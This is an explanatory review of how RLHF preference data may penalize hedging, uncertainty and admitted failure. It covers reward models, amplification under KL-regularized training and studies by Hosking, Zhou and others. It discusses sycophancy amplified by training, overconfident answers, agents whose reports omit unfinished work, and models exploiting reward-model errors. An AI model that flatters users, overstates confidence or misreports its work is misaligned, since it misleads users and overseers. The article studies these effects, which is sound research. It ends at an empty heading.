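# Human rater bias against hedging, uncertainty and admitted failure in preference data

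## How human judgments become a training signal, and what would count as a bias

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes them fluent but not good at following instructions, so developers train them further, partly on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Training on these judgments is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who make the judgments are called raters. Some are paid annotators, and others are ordinary users who vote on a chatbot's responses.

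Several studies report that raters mark down responses that express doubt or admit a limit, and that they miss more factual errors in confident-sounding text. The penalty varies across datasets and is often hard to separate from a reasonable dislike of unhelpful answers. If the penalty is real, a model trained on these ratings may come to sound more certain than its accuracy warrants. The size of that effect depends on the steps between a rater's choice and the finished model.

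### From a choice to a score

A rater reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better response. Preference data is a large collection of records, each holding a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Anthropic's early work gave raters an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they could not declare a tie, while the public voting site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) allows ties. Lambert explains in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce graded answers to a simple choice before training. A rater who found a hedged answer slightly worse then leaves the same record as one who found it far worse. Lambert also points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown, so both responses may be wrong, or both right.

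*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned human judgments into a training signal for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and because of cost, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor. Any one label therefore depends a good deal on chance and personal taste.

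Raters cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a language model with its last layer changed, so that it produces a single number, the reward, for each response. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

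The probability that a rater picks response A over response B to the same prompt is P = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where r(A) and r(B) are the responses' rewards. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Conversely, the reward gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), so a win rate (the share of comparisons that a response wins) converts directly to a difference in reward.

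To fit the reward model, the training software starts with the probability that the current rewards give to the rater's choice in each pair. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large when the rejected response has the higher reward. The software adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. InstructGPT's reward models, trained on about 33,000 prompts, predicted about 72% of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on and 70% of those made by other contractors.

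The data record which response the rater chose, but not why. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, that one number has to compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's psychology and the interface design. Any wording that tends to appear in chosen responses can earn reward. If raters reject hedged text slightly more often than the same text without the hedge, a well-fitted reward model will score hedged text slightly lower.

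In the last step the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring text more probable. Pushed without limit, this would drive the model into regions of text where the reward model is no longer accurate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, and training maximizes

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

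The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and β sets how much the drift costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution, which earlier work had already derived. In the best possible trained model, the probability of a response is proportional to

original probability × exp(r/β)

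When β is small, the penalty for drift is small, and small differences in reward have large effects. Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to develop DPO, which trains directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO aims at the same optimum, so a skew in the preference data also affects models trained this way.

### What a small tilt can do

As a hypothetical example, suppose that hedged answers win 46% of comparisons against otherwise equal answers, that the original model was equally likely to write either version, and that β is 0.05. The reward gap is then ln(54/46), or about 0.16, in favour of the unhedged answer. Training multiplies the odds of the unhedged answer by exp(0.16/0.05), or about 25. The raters' slight preference therefore reduces the share of answers that the model hedges from 50% to about 4%.

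Most of this comes from β. At β = 1, the same gap would leave the model at 54 to 46, exactly matching the raters' split, and at β = 0.1 the odds would be about 5 to 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) works through similar cases. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, a response that 70% of raters prefer gets a probability above 99%. With no penalty for drift, even a 51% majority makes the model give the majority's answer every time.

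A difference this small is also easy to miss. If the observed win rate is 46%, the usual formula for a sample proportion gives a 95% confidence interval that excludes 50% only after about 600 comparisons.

The illustration assumes a good deal:

- The 46% holds for every pair, and raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The reward model recovers the gap exactly.
- The original model is evenly balanced between hedging and not hedging.
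- Training runs all the way to the optimum.
- β is 0.05, a value picked for the example and not an industry standard. Its effect also depends on the scale of the rewards.

Real training may well amplify less. Developers often stop before the model reaches the optimum, and Xiao and colleagues accept that this weakens the effect but does not remove it. They also note that reward models tend to overfit their training data. In that case, dividing by β can partly correct badly scaled rewards, and it adds less distortion.

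The effect also depends on how often the original model hedged. A model that hedged in 99 of 100 responses would still hedge in about 80 after the same 25-fold shift. More generally, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the change in a behaviour shrinks towards zero when the original model almost always, or almost never, shows it. They add that finite data and limited optimization can alter the predicted amplification. These could increase it as well as reduce it, since a model can also learn to exploit errors in its reward model.

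The paper tested this mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the response with the highest reward was then chosen from several, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. So the direction of a reward gap predicts the direction of the change in behaviour, at least for agreement. According to one of the paper's theoretical results, the average of the log odds matters rather than the number of wins and losses, so a few pairs in which raters strongly favour one kind of response can outweigh many mild losses. For example, a strong preference for caution in a handful of medical answers could cancel a slight dislike of hedges everywhere else.

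### Five things the studies often merge

"Expressing uncertainty" covers several kinds of response, and raters could have quite different reasons for marking each of them down.

| Kind of response | Example | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "I think the treaty dates from 1648." | An answer in less certain wording |
| Calibrated statement of uncertainty | "I'm about 70% sure it was 1648," from a model that is right about 70% of the time when it gives that figure | An answer and a usable estimate of its reliability |
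| Admitted inability | "I don't know the date of that treaty." | No answer |
| Refusal | "I won't help you forge a signature." | No help, on grounds of policy or safety |
| Admitted failure | "I tried to fix the login bug, but two of the five tests still fail." | Partial work and a warning about the rest |

A reader can spot a hedge from the wording of a single response, but can judge calibration, the match between expressed confidence and how often the speaker is right, only across many answers. A model that puts "I think" in front of everything doesn't help readers tell which answers to trust. A plain statement, with neither a hedge nor a strengthener such as "I'm certain that", can be well calibrated if the model is nearly always right on that kind of question.

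Admitted inability and refusal are easy to confuse, because "I can't help with that" may express either. A classifier that searches preference data for such phrases will tend to treat the two as the same. Admitted failure comes after an attempt, and it comes mainly from AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks and then report to the user what they did and whether it worked.

### When a penalty is a bias

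For comparing the studies, bias means a penalty for hedging, uncertainty or admitted failure that remains when responses are equally correct and equally useful. A rater who prefers a correct answer to "I don't know" is not biased in this sense, because the correct answer is more useful.

One way to test for bias against hedges is to write the same answer with and without "I think" and see which version raters pick. However, the two versions are not always equally useful. If the model is right only 60% of the time on such questions, the hedge is a fair warning and the plain version misleads. If it is right 99% of the time, the hedge is unnecessary and a rater has good reason to mark it down. InstructGPT hedged unnecessarily when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, replying that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listing the factors involved.

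Testing for bias against admitted inability requires a different comparison, because a response that gives no answer is never as useful as a good answer. It should be compared with a wrong answer or with another response that also fails to answer. A refusal can be judged only after deciding whether the request should have been refused. Admitted failure is the clearest case in principle. If two reports describe the same unfinished work and only one admits that it is unfinished, that report is more accurate and more useful. Unbiased raters should prefer it, so even an equal split would suggest bias.

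Whether such a penalty counts as an error also depends on what the label is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. In the *extension* role, raters apply the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to review, and the designers may overrule them freely. In the *evidence* role, they supply independent information, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. In the *authority* role, they have standing to decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider population. Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, partly because OpenAI screened contractors for agreement with its researchers, and Anthropic's 2022 work under evidence, because Anthropic mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

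Under extension, where raters apply the designers' own judgment, a penalty on hedges is a mistake only if the designers would not have imposed it. OpenAI's designers wanted the opposite of a penalty and told contractors to reward epistemic humility. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this instruction is part of the reason InstructGPT hedged too much. Instructions can apparently lead raters to favor hedges, which is a reason not to treat the dislike of hedges as a fixed trait of raters.

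If raters' judgments are treated as an authority, there is no outside standard by which they could be wrong. If a representative group prefers blunt answers, the developer has some reason to follow that preference, though a few dozen contractors are hardly representative. If the judgments are treated as evidence about preferences, a penalty for hedging would be a finding, not an error, provided the choices reflect real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many do not, because people often answer without holding a view or form one on the spot from whatever is salient. In two datasets of value-laden ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers expect steadier choices when answers differ clearly in quality, but adding "I think" hardly makes such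 a difference. A 46% win rate for hedged answers could come from a slight dislike shared by all raters, or from a fifth of raters who pick the hedged answer only 30% of the time while the rest choose at random. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would learn the same gap in both cases.

The case for calling the penalty an error is strongest where labels serve as evidence about facts. Coyne recommends using labels this way for judgments of factual accuracy, such as whether a medication dose is correct. For matters of style, Coyne recommends extension, perhaps mixed with evidence about customers' tastes. A hedge is both a matter of style and a claim about how far to trust the answer, and raters seldom learn which of the two they should judge. InstructGPT's contractors had to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne observes that such an instruction leaves open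 whether a rater should apply company policy, a personal standard or the community's. Coyne's remedy is to collect separate labels for separate qualities. Developers could then see whether a hedged answer lost on accuracy or on style, which a single overall choice cannot show.

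## Raters miss more factual errors in assertive text

Coyne's remedy, separate labels for accuracy and style, helps only if style does not sway a rater's judgment of accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* and found that style probably does sway that judgment. Their paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, is the founding experiment on the question. Its models date from 2023, so the exact error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

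### What an overall score captures

Hosking and colleagues began with the single quality score that many evaluations rely on. Four models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers added the reference texts that came with the prompts, for a total of 900 outputs. Two separate groups of raters from the crowdworking site Prolific judged them. One group scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. The other group checked it for ten kinds of error:

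- factual errors
- inconsistency with the prompt
- self-contradiction
- irrelevance
- refusal of a reasonable request
- repetition
- wrong format or length
- poor grammar or spelling
- harmful content
- acting beyond a chatbot's scope, for example by offering to make a phone call

The researchers then estimated how many points each kind of error took off the quality score. They used a Lasso regression, which penalizes large weights and sets the weakest ones to zero. Refusal took off the most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt took off much less, and four of the ten kinds of error had a weight of zero.

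Those zeros mean little, because the four kinds were also the rarest. With the penalty the researchers chose (α = 0.01, in the usual formulation), an error that occurs in 1% of outputs, independently of other errors, gets a weight only if it lowers the rating by more than about one point on the five-point scale. The penalty cannot explain why refusal came first, though, because the Lasso shrinks the weights of rarer errors more, and raters marked refusals in about 2% of outputs and factual errors in about 6%.

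A heavy penalty for refusing a reasonable request is not a bias in the sense used here, since the user gets no help. The low weight of factual errors is more worrying, but raters may either not mind these errors much or not notice them. The people who gave the quality scores were not told to check facts. Those who marked errors were told to use Wikipedia or Google, and even they agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Such noisy labels pull a regression weight towards zero even when raters care about accuracy.

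Votes in larger datasets suggest that raters do reward accuracy to some extent. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare pairs of responses on 40 traits, including factual correctness and confidence. It then measured how well these labels agreed with human votes using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a sample of 10,000 Arena conversations, kappa was 0.35 for factual correctness and 0.23 for confident statements. This means that when the labels separated the two responses, users picked the one labelled more accurate about 68% of the time and the one labelled more confident about 62% of the time. The labels separated more pairs on confidence (43%) than on correctness (30%), so the two traits predicted votes about equally well across the whole sample.

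However, these accuracy labels are weak evidence. On a check of 101 pairs, Gemini and the human labelers chose the same response as more factually correct only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Responses labeled accurate also tended to be labeled confident, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that the labeling model's biases exaggerate the overlap. If Gemini also mistakes confident wording for accuracy, raters were rewarding confidence in some of the cases where they appeared to reward accuracy.

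### The same tasks in a cautious and an authoritative voice

To find out whether tone affects the error labels themselves, Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment:

1. Five models answered the same kinds of prompts under hidden system prompts, which are instructions that the model receives and the rater never sees. One told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline condition had no instruction about style.
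2. One group of raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5.
3. A second group marked errors. The researchers dropped harmfulness, grammar and scope because such errors were so rare.
4. A third group scored how assertive and how complex each response was. Their scores confirmed that the hidden prompts had changed the style as intended.
5. The authors checked 300 examples for each error type themselves, to serve as the "expert" standard.

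In all, 1,500 outputs received 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. Hosking (2024) later explained in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* that the fifth step was necessary because a model told to sound knowledgeable might actually make fewer mistakes. Raters would then be right to mark fewer errors.

The rates below leave out responses that refused to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistency with prompt, raters | Inconsistency with prompt, authors |
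|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Raters reported fewer factual errors than the authors in every condition, and the gap was largest for assertive text. The authors found the most errors in assertive answers and the fewest in cautious ones, while the raters' ranking of the three tones was the reverse. Raters reported nearly the same rate of factual errors in simple and complex text.

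Lack of time probably explains much of the general undercount. Raters earned 60 pence for checking a pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. That left little time to look anything up. Carelessness is a less likely cause. The researchers included responses to a different prompt as a check, and raters scored these lower than the proper response more than 97% of the time.

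Crowdworkers did worse in *Style Over Substance* (July 2023), which compared them with experts on answers with planted errors and scored the answers on the Elo scale used in chess. The crowdworkers' accuracy judgments gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major factual errors 955, which means the correct answer would win about 51% of comparisons. Experts were much better at finding the errors, though not perfect. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed an intentionally simple attention check, despite prior screening and a bonus for passing. Raters also misjudge computer programs, which take even more effort to check.

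Raters also missed more repetition in assertive text. Repetition is visible on the page, so lack of time to look things up cannot fully explain the effect of tone. The authors found repetition in 10.5% of assertive responses, while the raters found it in 1.2%. At baseline the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. Complex language had a similar effect (15.2% against 3.2%), so an authoritative voice is not the only thing that makes raters overlook repetition.

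### How much of this is tone

The experts' percentages for factual errors come from small samples. They match 6 of 48 cautious responses, 12 of 59 baseline responses and 14 of 57 assertive responses. A rough calculation from these counts, treating the responses as independent, suggests that the gap between raters and experts is about 17 points wider for assertive text than for cautious text, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 32 points. The gap is only about 6 points wider for assertive text than for baseline text, and the interval for that difference easily includes zero.

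The statistically stronger comparison is harder to interpret because it depends on the cautious condition, where the most changed besides tone. The cautious prompt raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues removed refusals from the main analysis and report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions. But the remaining cautious answers are a selected set, because they cover only the prompts that the model still attempted. They also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which Hosking and colleagues give as the reason they contained fewer errors.

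Some of the cautious answers were also less useful. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B, under the cautious prompt, said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could dislike that answer for not addressing the question, without being biased against hedges. Meta's Llama 2, with no instruction about tone, warned that making sloe gin might be illegal and advised against trying. Under the assertive prompt, it began giving the recipe. The assertive prompt therefore affected whether Llama 2 helped the user as well as how confident it sounded.

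Low quality may in turn have made raters suspect factual errors. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters a response to the wrong prompt, the raters also marked it as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement less true. The researchers think raters form a quick overall impression that influences their answers to specific questions. If so, some of the extra factual errors raters reported in cautious text may reflect irritation with unhelpful answers.

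Another weakness, which the authors acknowledge, is that they served as the experts themselves. They knew the hypothesis and could see each response's tone, so they could have unintentionally searched assertive responses harder for errors. Hosking argues that their stake in the study gave them a reason to check every output carefully. Independent fact-checkers who saw the claims stripped of their tone would have avoided this problem.

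A later preregistered experiment, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), separates tone from content more cleanly. A language model rewrote each answer in hedged, plain and emphatic versions without changing its substance. The 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, read one version of the AI's answer, and judged again. On average, hedged answers moved them 10.6 points towards the AI's position, plain answers 15.6 and emphatic answers 13.2. So wording alone changes how far people believe a response, at least when factual claims and opinions are pooled.

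This study did not test whether people miss errors, because the AI's factual answers were always correct. Strengtheners such as "undoubtedly" persuaded people less than plain statements did, and they were no better than hedges at getting people to change sides. The advantage of assertive text over cautious text may therefore come mostly from the absence of hedges. Wu and colleagues noticed that their model left hedges out by default, so ordinary chatbot prose already had that advantage.

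### Assertiveness, quality scores and training

Missed errors in assertive text matter for training if that text also gets higher overall scores. In the second experiment of Hosking and colleagues, rated assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, compared with 0.53 for complexity. The assertive prompt slightly raised average quality ratings, and the cautious prompt produced the lowest-rated responses.

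The paper acknowledges that the direction of this relationship is unsettled. Confident wording may make an answer seem better, or a good answer may come across as more confident. Raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, which blurs the two explanations because a good answer is usually persuasive. The second explanation fits a result in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), where participants perceived genuine answers as more confident than hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact), and hallucinations as more confident than refusals. The answers may also have differed in wording.

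The correlation of 0.68 probably also overstates the relationship in ordinary preference data. The researchers deliberately produced very cautious and very assertive responses, and a wider spread tends to strengthen a correlation. If the calculation included refusals, they would have raised it further, since a refusal scores low on both scales. Studies that count hedges in preference datasets better estimate the size of the bias in real training data.

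Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. They plotted average quality against average assertiveness for each model and hidden prompt. At the same level of quality, Llama 2 13B was more assertive than the other models, and Command 52B was less assertive. Llama 2, unlike Command, had gone through on-policy RLHF, which uses newly written responses. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

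They call this evidence preliminary, which seems right. Command could not serve as a control without human feedback, because Cohere had fine-tuned it on preference scores. The two models also differed in size, training data and developer, and Llama 2 was the only model in the comparison trained with on-policy RLHF. Two of the three authors worked at Cohere, so they were comparing their employer's model with a competitor's. The paper suggests a better test that would start from the same base model and vary only the training.

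The comparison is better evidence for a more modest point, that quality and assertiveness do not always increase together. Command 52B had the highest average quality score of the five models, 3.72 out of 5 compared with 3.52 for Llama 2, but sounded less assertive than others of similar quality. Developers can therefore choose a model that raters like without choosing the most confident-sounding one. Hosking and colleagues leave open whether quality and assertiveness can be separated completely.

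### When raters can tell what is wrong

Tone should matter less once people know whether an answer is right. In *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a sign of the model's confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a change in wording, while others came with sources or with neither. These indicators had a small effect on how people perceived the chatbot, which disappeared when participants learned whether the answer was correct. The study measured impressions, not error detection, but it suggests that giving raters verified answers would remove much of the influence of tone.

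A hedge can still help raters who lack verified answers if it appears on the wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) asked 210 people to judge recorded puzzle games in which an AI placed pieces that a human partner described. When participants saw only the AI's usual message and not the board, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell right from wrong. In another condition, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, plus a hedge on the wrong placements only. Participants then accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of correct ones.

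The researchers knew which placements were wrong, an advantage a deployed model lacks. When they placed the hedges according to the model's uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors, participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. Hosking and colleagues' cautious prompt had a similar flaw because it instructed the models to sound unsure about everything, including what they got right.

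## Hedges appear more often in rejected answers

Hosking and colleagues told some of their models to sound unsure, so their raters saw far more doubt than ordinary training data contains. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a penalty on hedging in preference data that developers had already released, and found a small one. They also scored hedged phrases with a reward model, compared models before and after training on human feedback, and tested how people act on hedges.

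The researchers ran their models between June and November 2023, so the results on model behavior describe systems such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, which are several generations old.

### Counting hedges in four datasets

To build a list of hedges, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models 284 multiple-choice exam questions under 49 instructions, most of which asked the model to convey how certain it was. They read the responses, wrote search patterns for the phrases they found, and checked 100 random matches by hand. After six rounds of this, the patterns were right more than 90% of the time. The final list had 105 hedges, such as "I'm not sure" and "it could be", and 76 strengtheners, such as "I am certain" and "undoubtedly".

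They then looked for hedges and strengtheners in four public datasets:

- **WebGPT comparisons** (OpenAI): answers to questions, written with the help of web search
- **Summarize from Feedback** (OpenAI): pairs of summaries, mostly of online posts
- **Helpful and Harmless** (Anthropic): conversations with a chatbot
- **Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise** (published under the name Dahoas): pairs of responses to instructions

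Hedges appear in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners are also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), although Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to favor them. Both differences are statistically significant.

The pairwise comparisons also show a penalty on hedges. Raters preferred hedged texts 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones, so they showed no preference for strengtheners either.

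The paper does not define these percentages. "9% less often" could mean that hedged texts won 45.5% of comparisons against plain ones, a gap of nine points, or that they won 9% fewer comparisons than the plain texts, which gives 47.6%. The overall counts fit the nine-point gap better. Of all responses with a hedge, 47.1% were chosen (4.47 out of 9.49). That figure includes pairs in which both responses hedge, which pull it toward 50% because one of the two is always chosen. If the counts pool all the pairs, hedged responses won at most 47.1% of the pairs in which only one response hedged.

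The 45.5% win rate is close to the 46% in the earlier hypothetical training run, so a penalty this size could matter a good deal if training amplifies it.

### What the count includes

The search patterns match admissions of inability as well as hedges. The most frequent phrases on the list include "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I don't know", which aren't hedges when no answer follows. These matches could create a penalty unrelated to cautious wording.

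Other matches may not express the model's confidence. "It is possible" also occurs in "it is possible to renew online", and "I know", the third most common strengthener, also occurs in "I know how hard this is". In the summary data, a hedge may come from the person who wrote the original post. For example, a good summary of a post by someone who can't decide whether to move out might well contain "I'm not sure". If such false matches are equally common in chosen and rejected texts, they make the measured penalty smaller than the real one.

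Zhou and colleagues checked the patterns on exam answers and warn that other researchers may need to adapt them for different kinds of text. Summaries and chatbot conversations are very different from exam answers, so the patterns may have been less than 90% accurate on them.

Length could also distort the count, because a longer response has more chances to contain any given phrase. The raw rates understate the penalty if chosen responses were longer on average, and overstate it if they were shorter.

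The synthetic dataset is a more serious problem. Zhou and colleagues treat all four datasets as records of human choices, but their paper does not identify who or what labeled the synthetic one. Neither does *Reward model trained from human feedback*, which documents a reward model that the open-source chatbot project OpenAssistant trained on the same four datasets. The reward model's accuracy is a strong clue, however, because it picked the chosen response in 99.88% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 61.57% for WebGPT, 71.47% for the summaries and 69.25% for Anthropic's conversations.

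Human choices are rarely that predictable. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern makes the chosen and rejected synthetic responses trivial to tell apart. This would happen if, for example, a stronger model had written all the chosen responses and a weaker model all the rejected ones, and nobody had compared them. Any difference in hedging would then come from how the two models write and wouldn't be evidence about raters.

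The paper gives only combined rates, so readers cannot exclude the synthetic pairs, whose influence depends on how Zhou and colleagues combined the datasets. According to *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Anthropic's dataset contains about 170,000 human comparisons and the summary dataset about 179,000. These two would strongly influence the combined rate if all pairs were pooled, whereas the synthetic data would count for a quarter of it if the four datasets' rates were averaged. Later analyses, including one of Anthropic's data, examine the datasets separately and find that the penalty varies between them.

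Such small gaps can be statistically significant because the datasets are large. With a hundred thousand pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.2 percentage points in how often hedges appear. The gap of 0.55 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but a significance test can't identify its cause.

### A reward model's scores for bare phrases

A reward model trained on this data should learn the raters' dislike of hedges. To check, Zhou and colleagues used OpenAssistant's reward model to score 183 combinations of a question of the form "What is the capital of X?" and a phrase such as "I think it's". They used 30 phrases that language models commonly produce. Plain phrases averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

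The order matches the dataset count, but the gaps are far too large to come from the raters' preferences alone. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 5.9 between plain and hedged phrases means a rater would pick the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the preference data, raters probably picked it closer to 55% of the time.

One likely reason is that the phrases, such as "I think it's" and "I'm certain it's", were scored without the name of a capital after them. OpenAssistant had trained the model on complete responses, so the model's scores for unfinished sentences may not reflect how it would treat the same words in a real answer. The model may also have been reacting to something other than confidence, since many of the hedges in the study are long and awkward. One of them, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, maybe it's", begins like a refusal.

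The synthetic data could also have contributed. A reward model that learns a surface pattern from machine-written pairs will apply it elsewhere, and a short plain phrase might happen to fit that pattern. The probe is therefore weak evidence about the size and cause of the penalty. The existence of a penalty is more credible, because reward models also gave hedged answers lower scores in later tests that added hedges to full answers, such as those in *One Bias After Another* (2026).

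### Models before and after training on feedback

If models learn this penalty in training, they should hedge less afterwards. Zhou and colleagues compared three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family: davinci, a base model trained only to predict text; text-davinci-002, fine-tuned on examples of good answers; and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The models trained with RLHF produced more strengtheners than hedges, while the base and fine-tuned models did the opposite.

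The instructions probably explain why this result differs from the dataset count, which found no preference for strengtheners. Most of them required the model to express its certainty. A model that follows such an instruction cannot give a plain answer and has to choose between a hedge and a strengthener, and strengtheners beat hedges in the preference data. Without such an instruction, only about 5% of answers contained any marker of confidence, compared with 65% with one. In ordinary chatbot use, the penalty on hedges should therefore lead to more plain statements rather than more statements like "I'm certain".

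The comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI may have changed the training data or other methods between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and it has not published the preference data behind the later model. Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 with both fine-tuning on examples and RLHF, so either step could have changed how they express confidence. There were also exceptions. The smallest Llama 2 chat model used more hedges than strengtheners, although Meta had trained it in the same way as the larger ones. Claude Instant also used more hedges than strengtheners, while Claude 2 was fairly balanced.

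*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) includes a cleaner experiment, which holds the model fixed and changes only the preference data used for DPO. Training on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data led to confident false answers on 7.72% of factual queries, against 7.32% for UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated the responses. The choice of dataset may therefore affect confident errors, but the difference is only 0.4 percentage points, and the experiment does not show that hedges in the data caused it.

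Newer models still seldom hedge on their own. In puzzle experiments by Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 used generic hedges less than 1% of the time. The models sometimes asked the human to clarify which piece they meant. GPT-5 did this most often, in 16.7% of turns when it was given the board as an image. The rarity of generic hedges is consistent with a lasting effect of rater preferences, but many other parts of training could also cause it.

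### People can use hedges when they fit the errors

The penalty would matter less if readers ignored hedges. Zhou and colleagues tested whether they do by showing 25 people in the United States difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an answer from an AI agent named Marvin. Participants saw "I'm sure it's" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's", but not the city. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer themselves.

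| Wording | How often participants relied on it | Average score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86% | 4.03 |
| Strengthened | 89% | 0.82 |
| Hedged | 10% | −1.86 |

Participants treated plain statements almost exactly like strengthened ones, so a model that drops its hedges sounds confident even if it never uses a strengthener.

The low figure for hedges comes mostly from strong hedges. Participants relied on answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 44% for "I think it's" and 64% for "I believe it's". These milder phrases are common in everyday speech, and readers evidently disagree about how much doubt they convey.

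Reliance also varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar task with bilingual speakers, who relied on strengthened answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. The speakers were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge carries less information.

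In a second part of the study, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people learn to use hedges well. New groups of 25 played 50 rounds each and saw Marvin's complete answer. Participants earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking the answer up themselves. They learned their result after each round. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a participant who always relied on it would score zero.

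When every hedge came with a wrong answer and every strengthener with a right one, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on nearly all the strengthened answers and almost none of the hedged ones. Raters therefore penalize hedges even though people can make good use of them.

Another group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. They made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time afterwards, even though Marvin's wording again matched its accuracy. A third group, which saw five correct answers with hedges, did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%. Unnecessary hedges also led to worse choices, but the effect did not last as long as that of false confidence.

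The 97% is close to a best case. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who were not trying, but this probably also removed some who had tried and failed. More importantly, Marvin's hedges were perfect because the researchers knew the answers. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that a real model that hedged whenever its own uncertainty was above the median would hedge on 57 to 68% of wrong moves, but also on 41 to 48% of correct ones.

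### Hedged answers may simply have been worse

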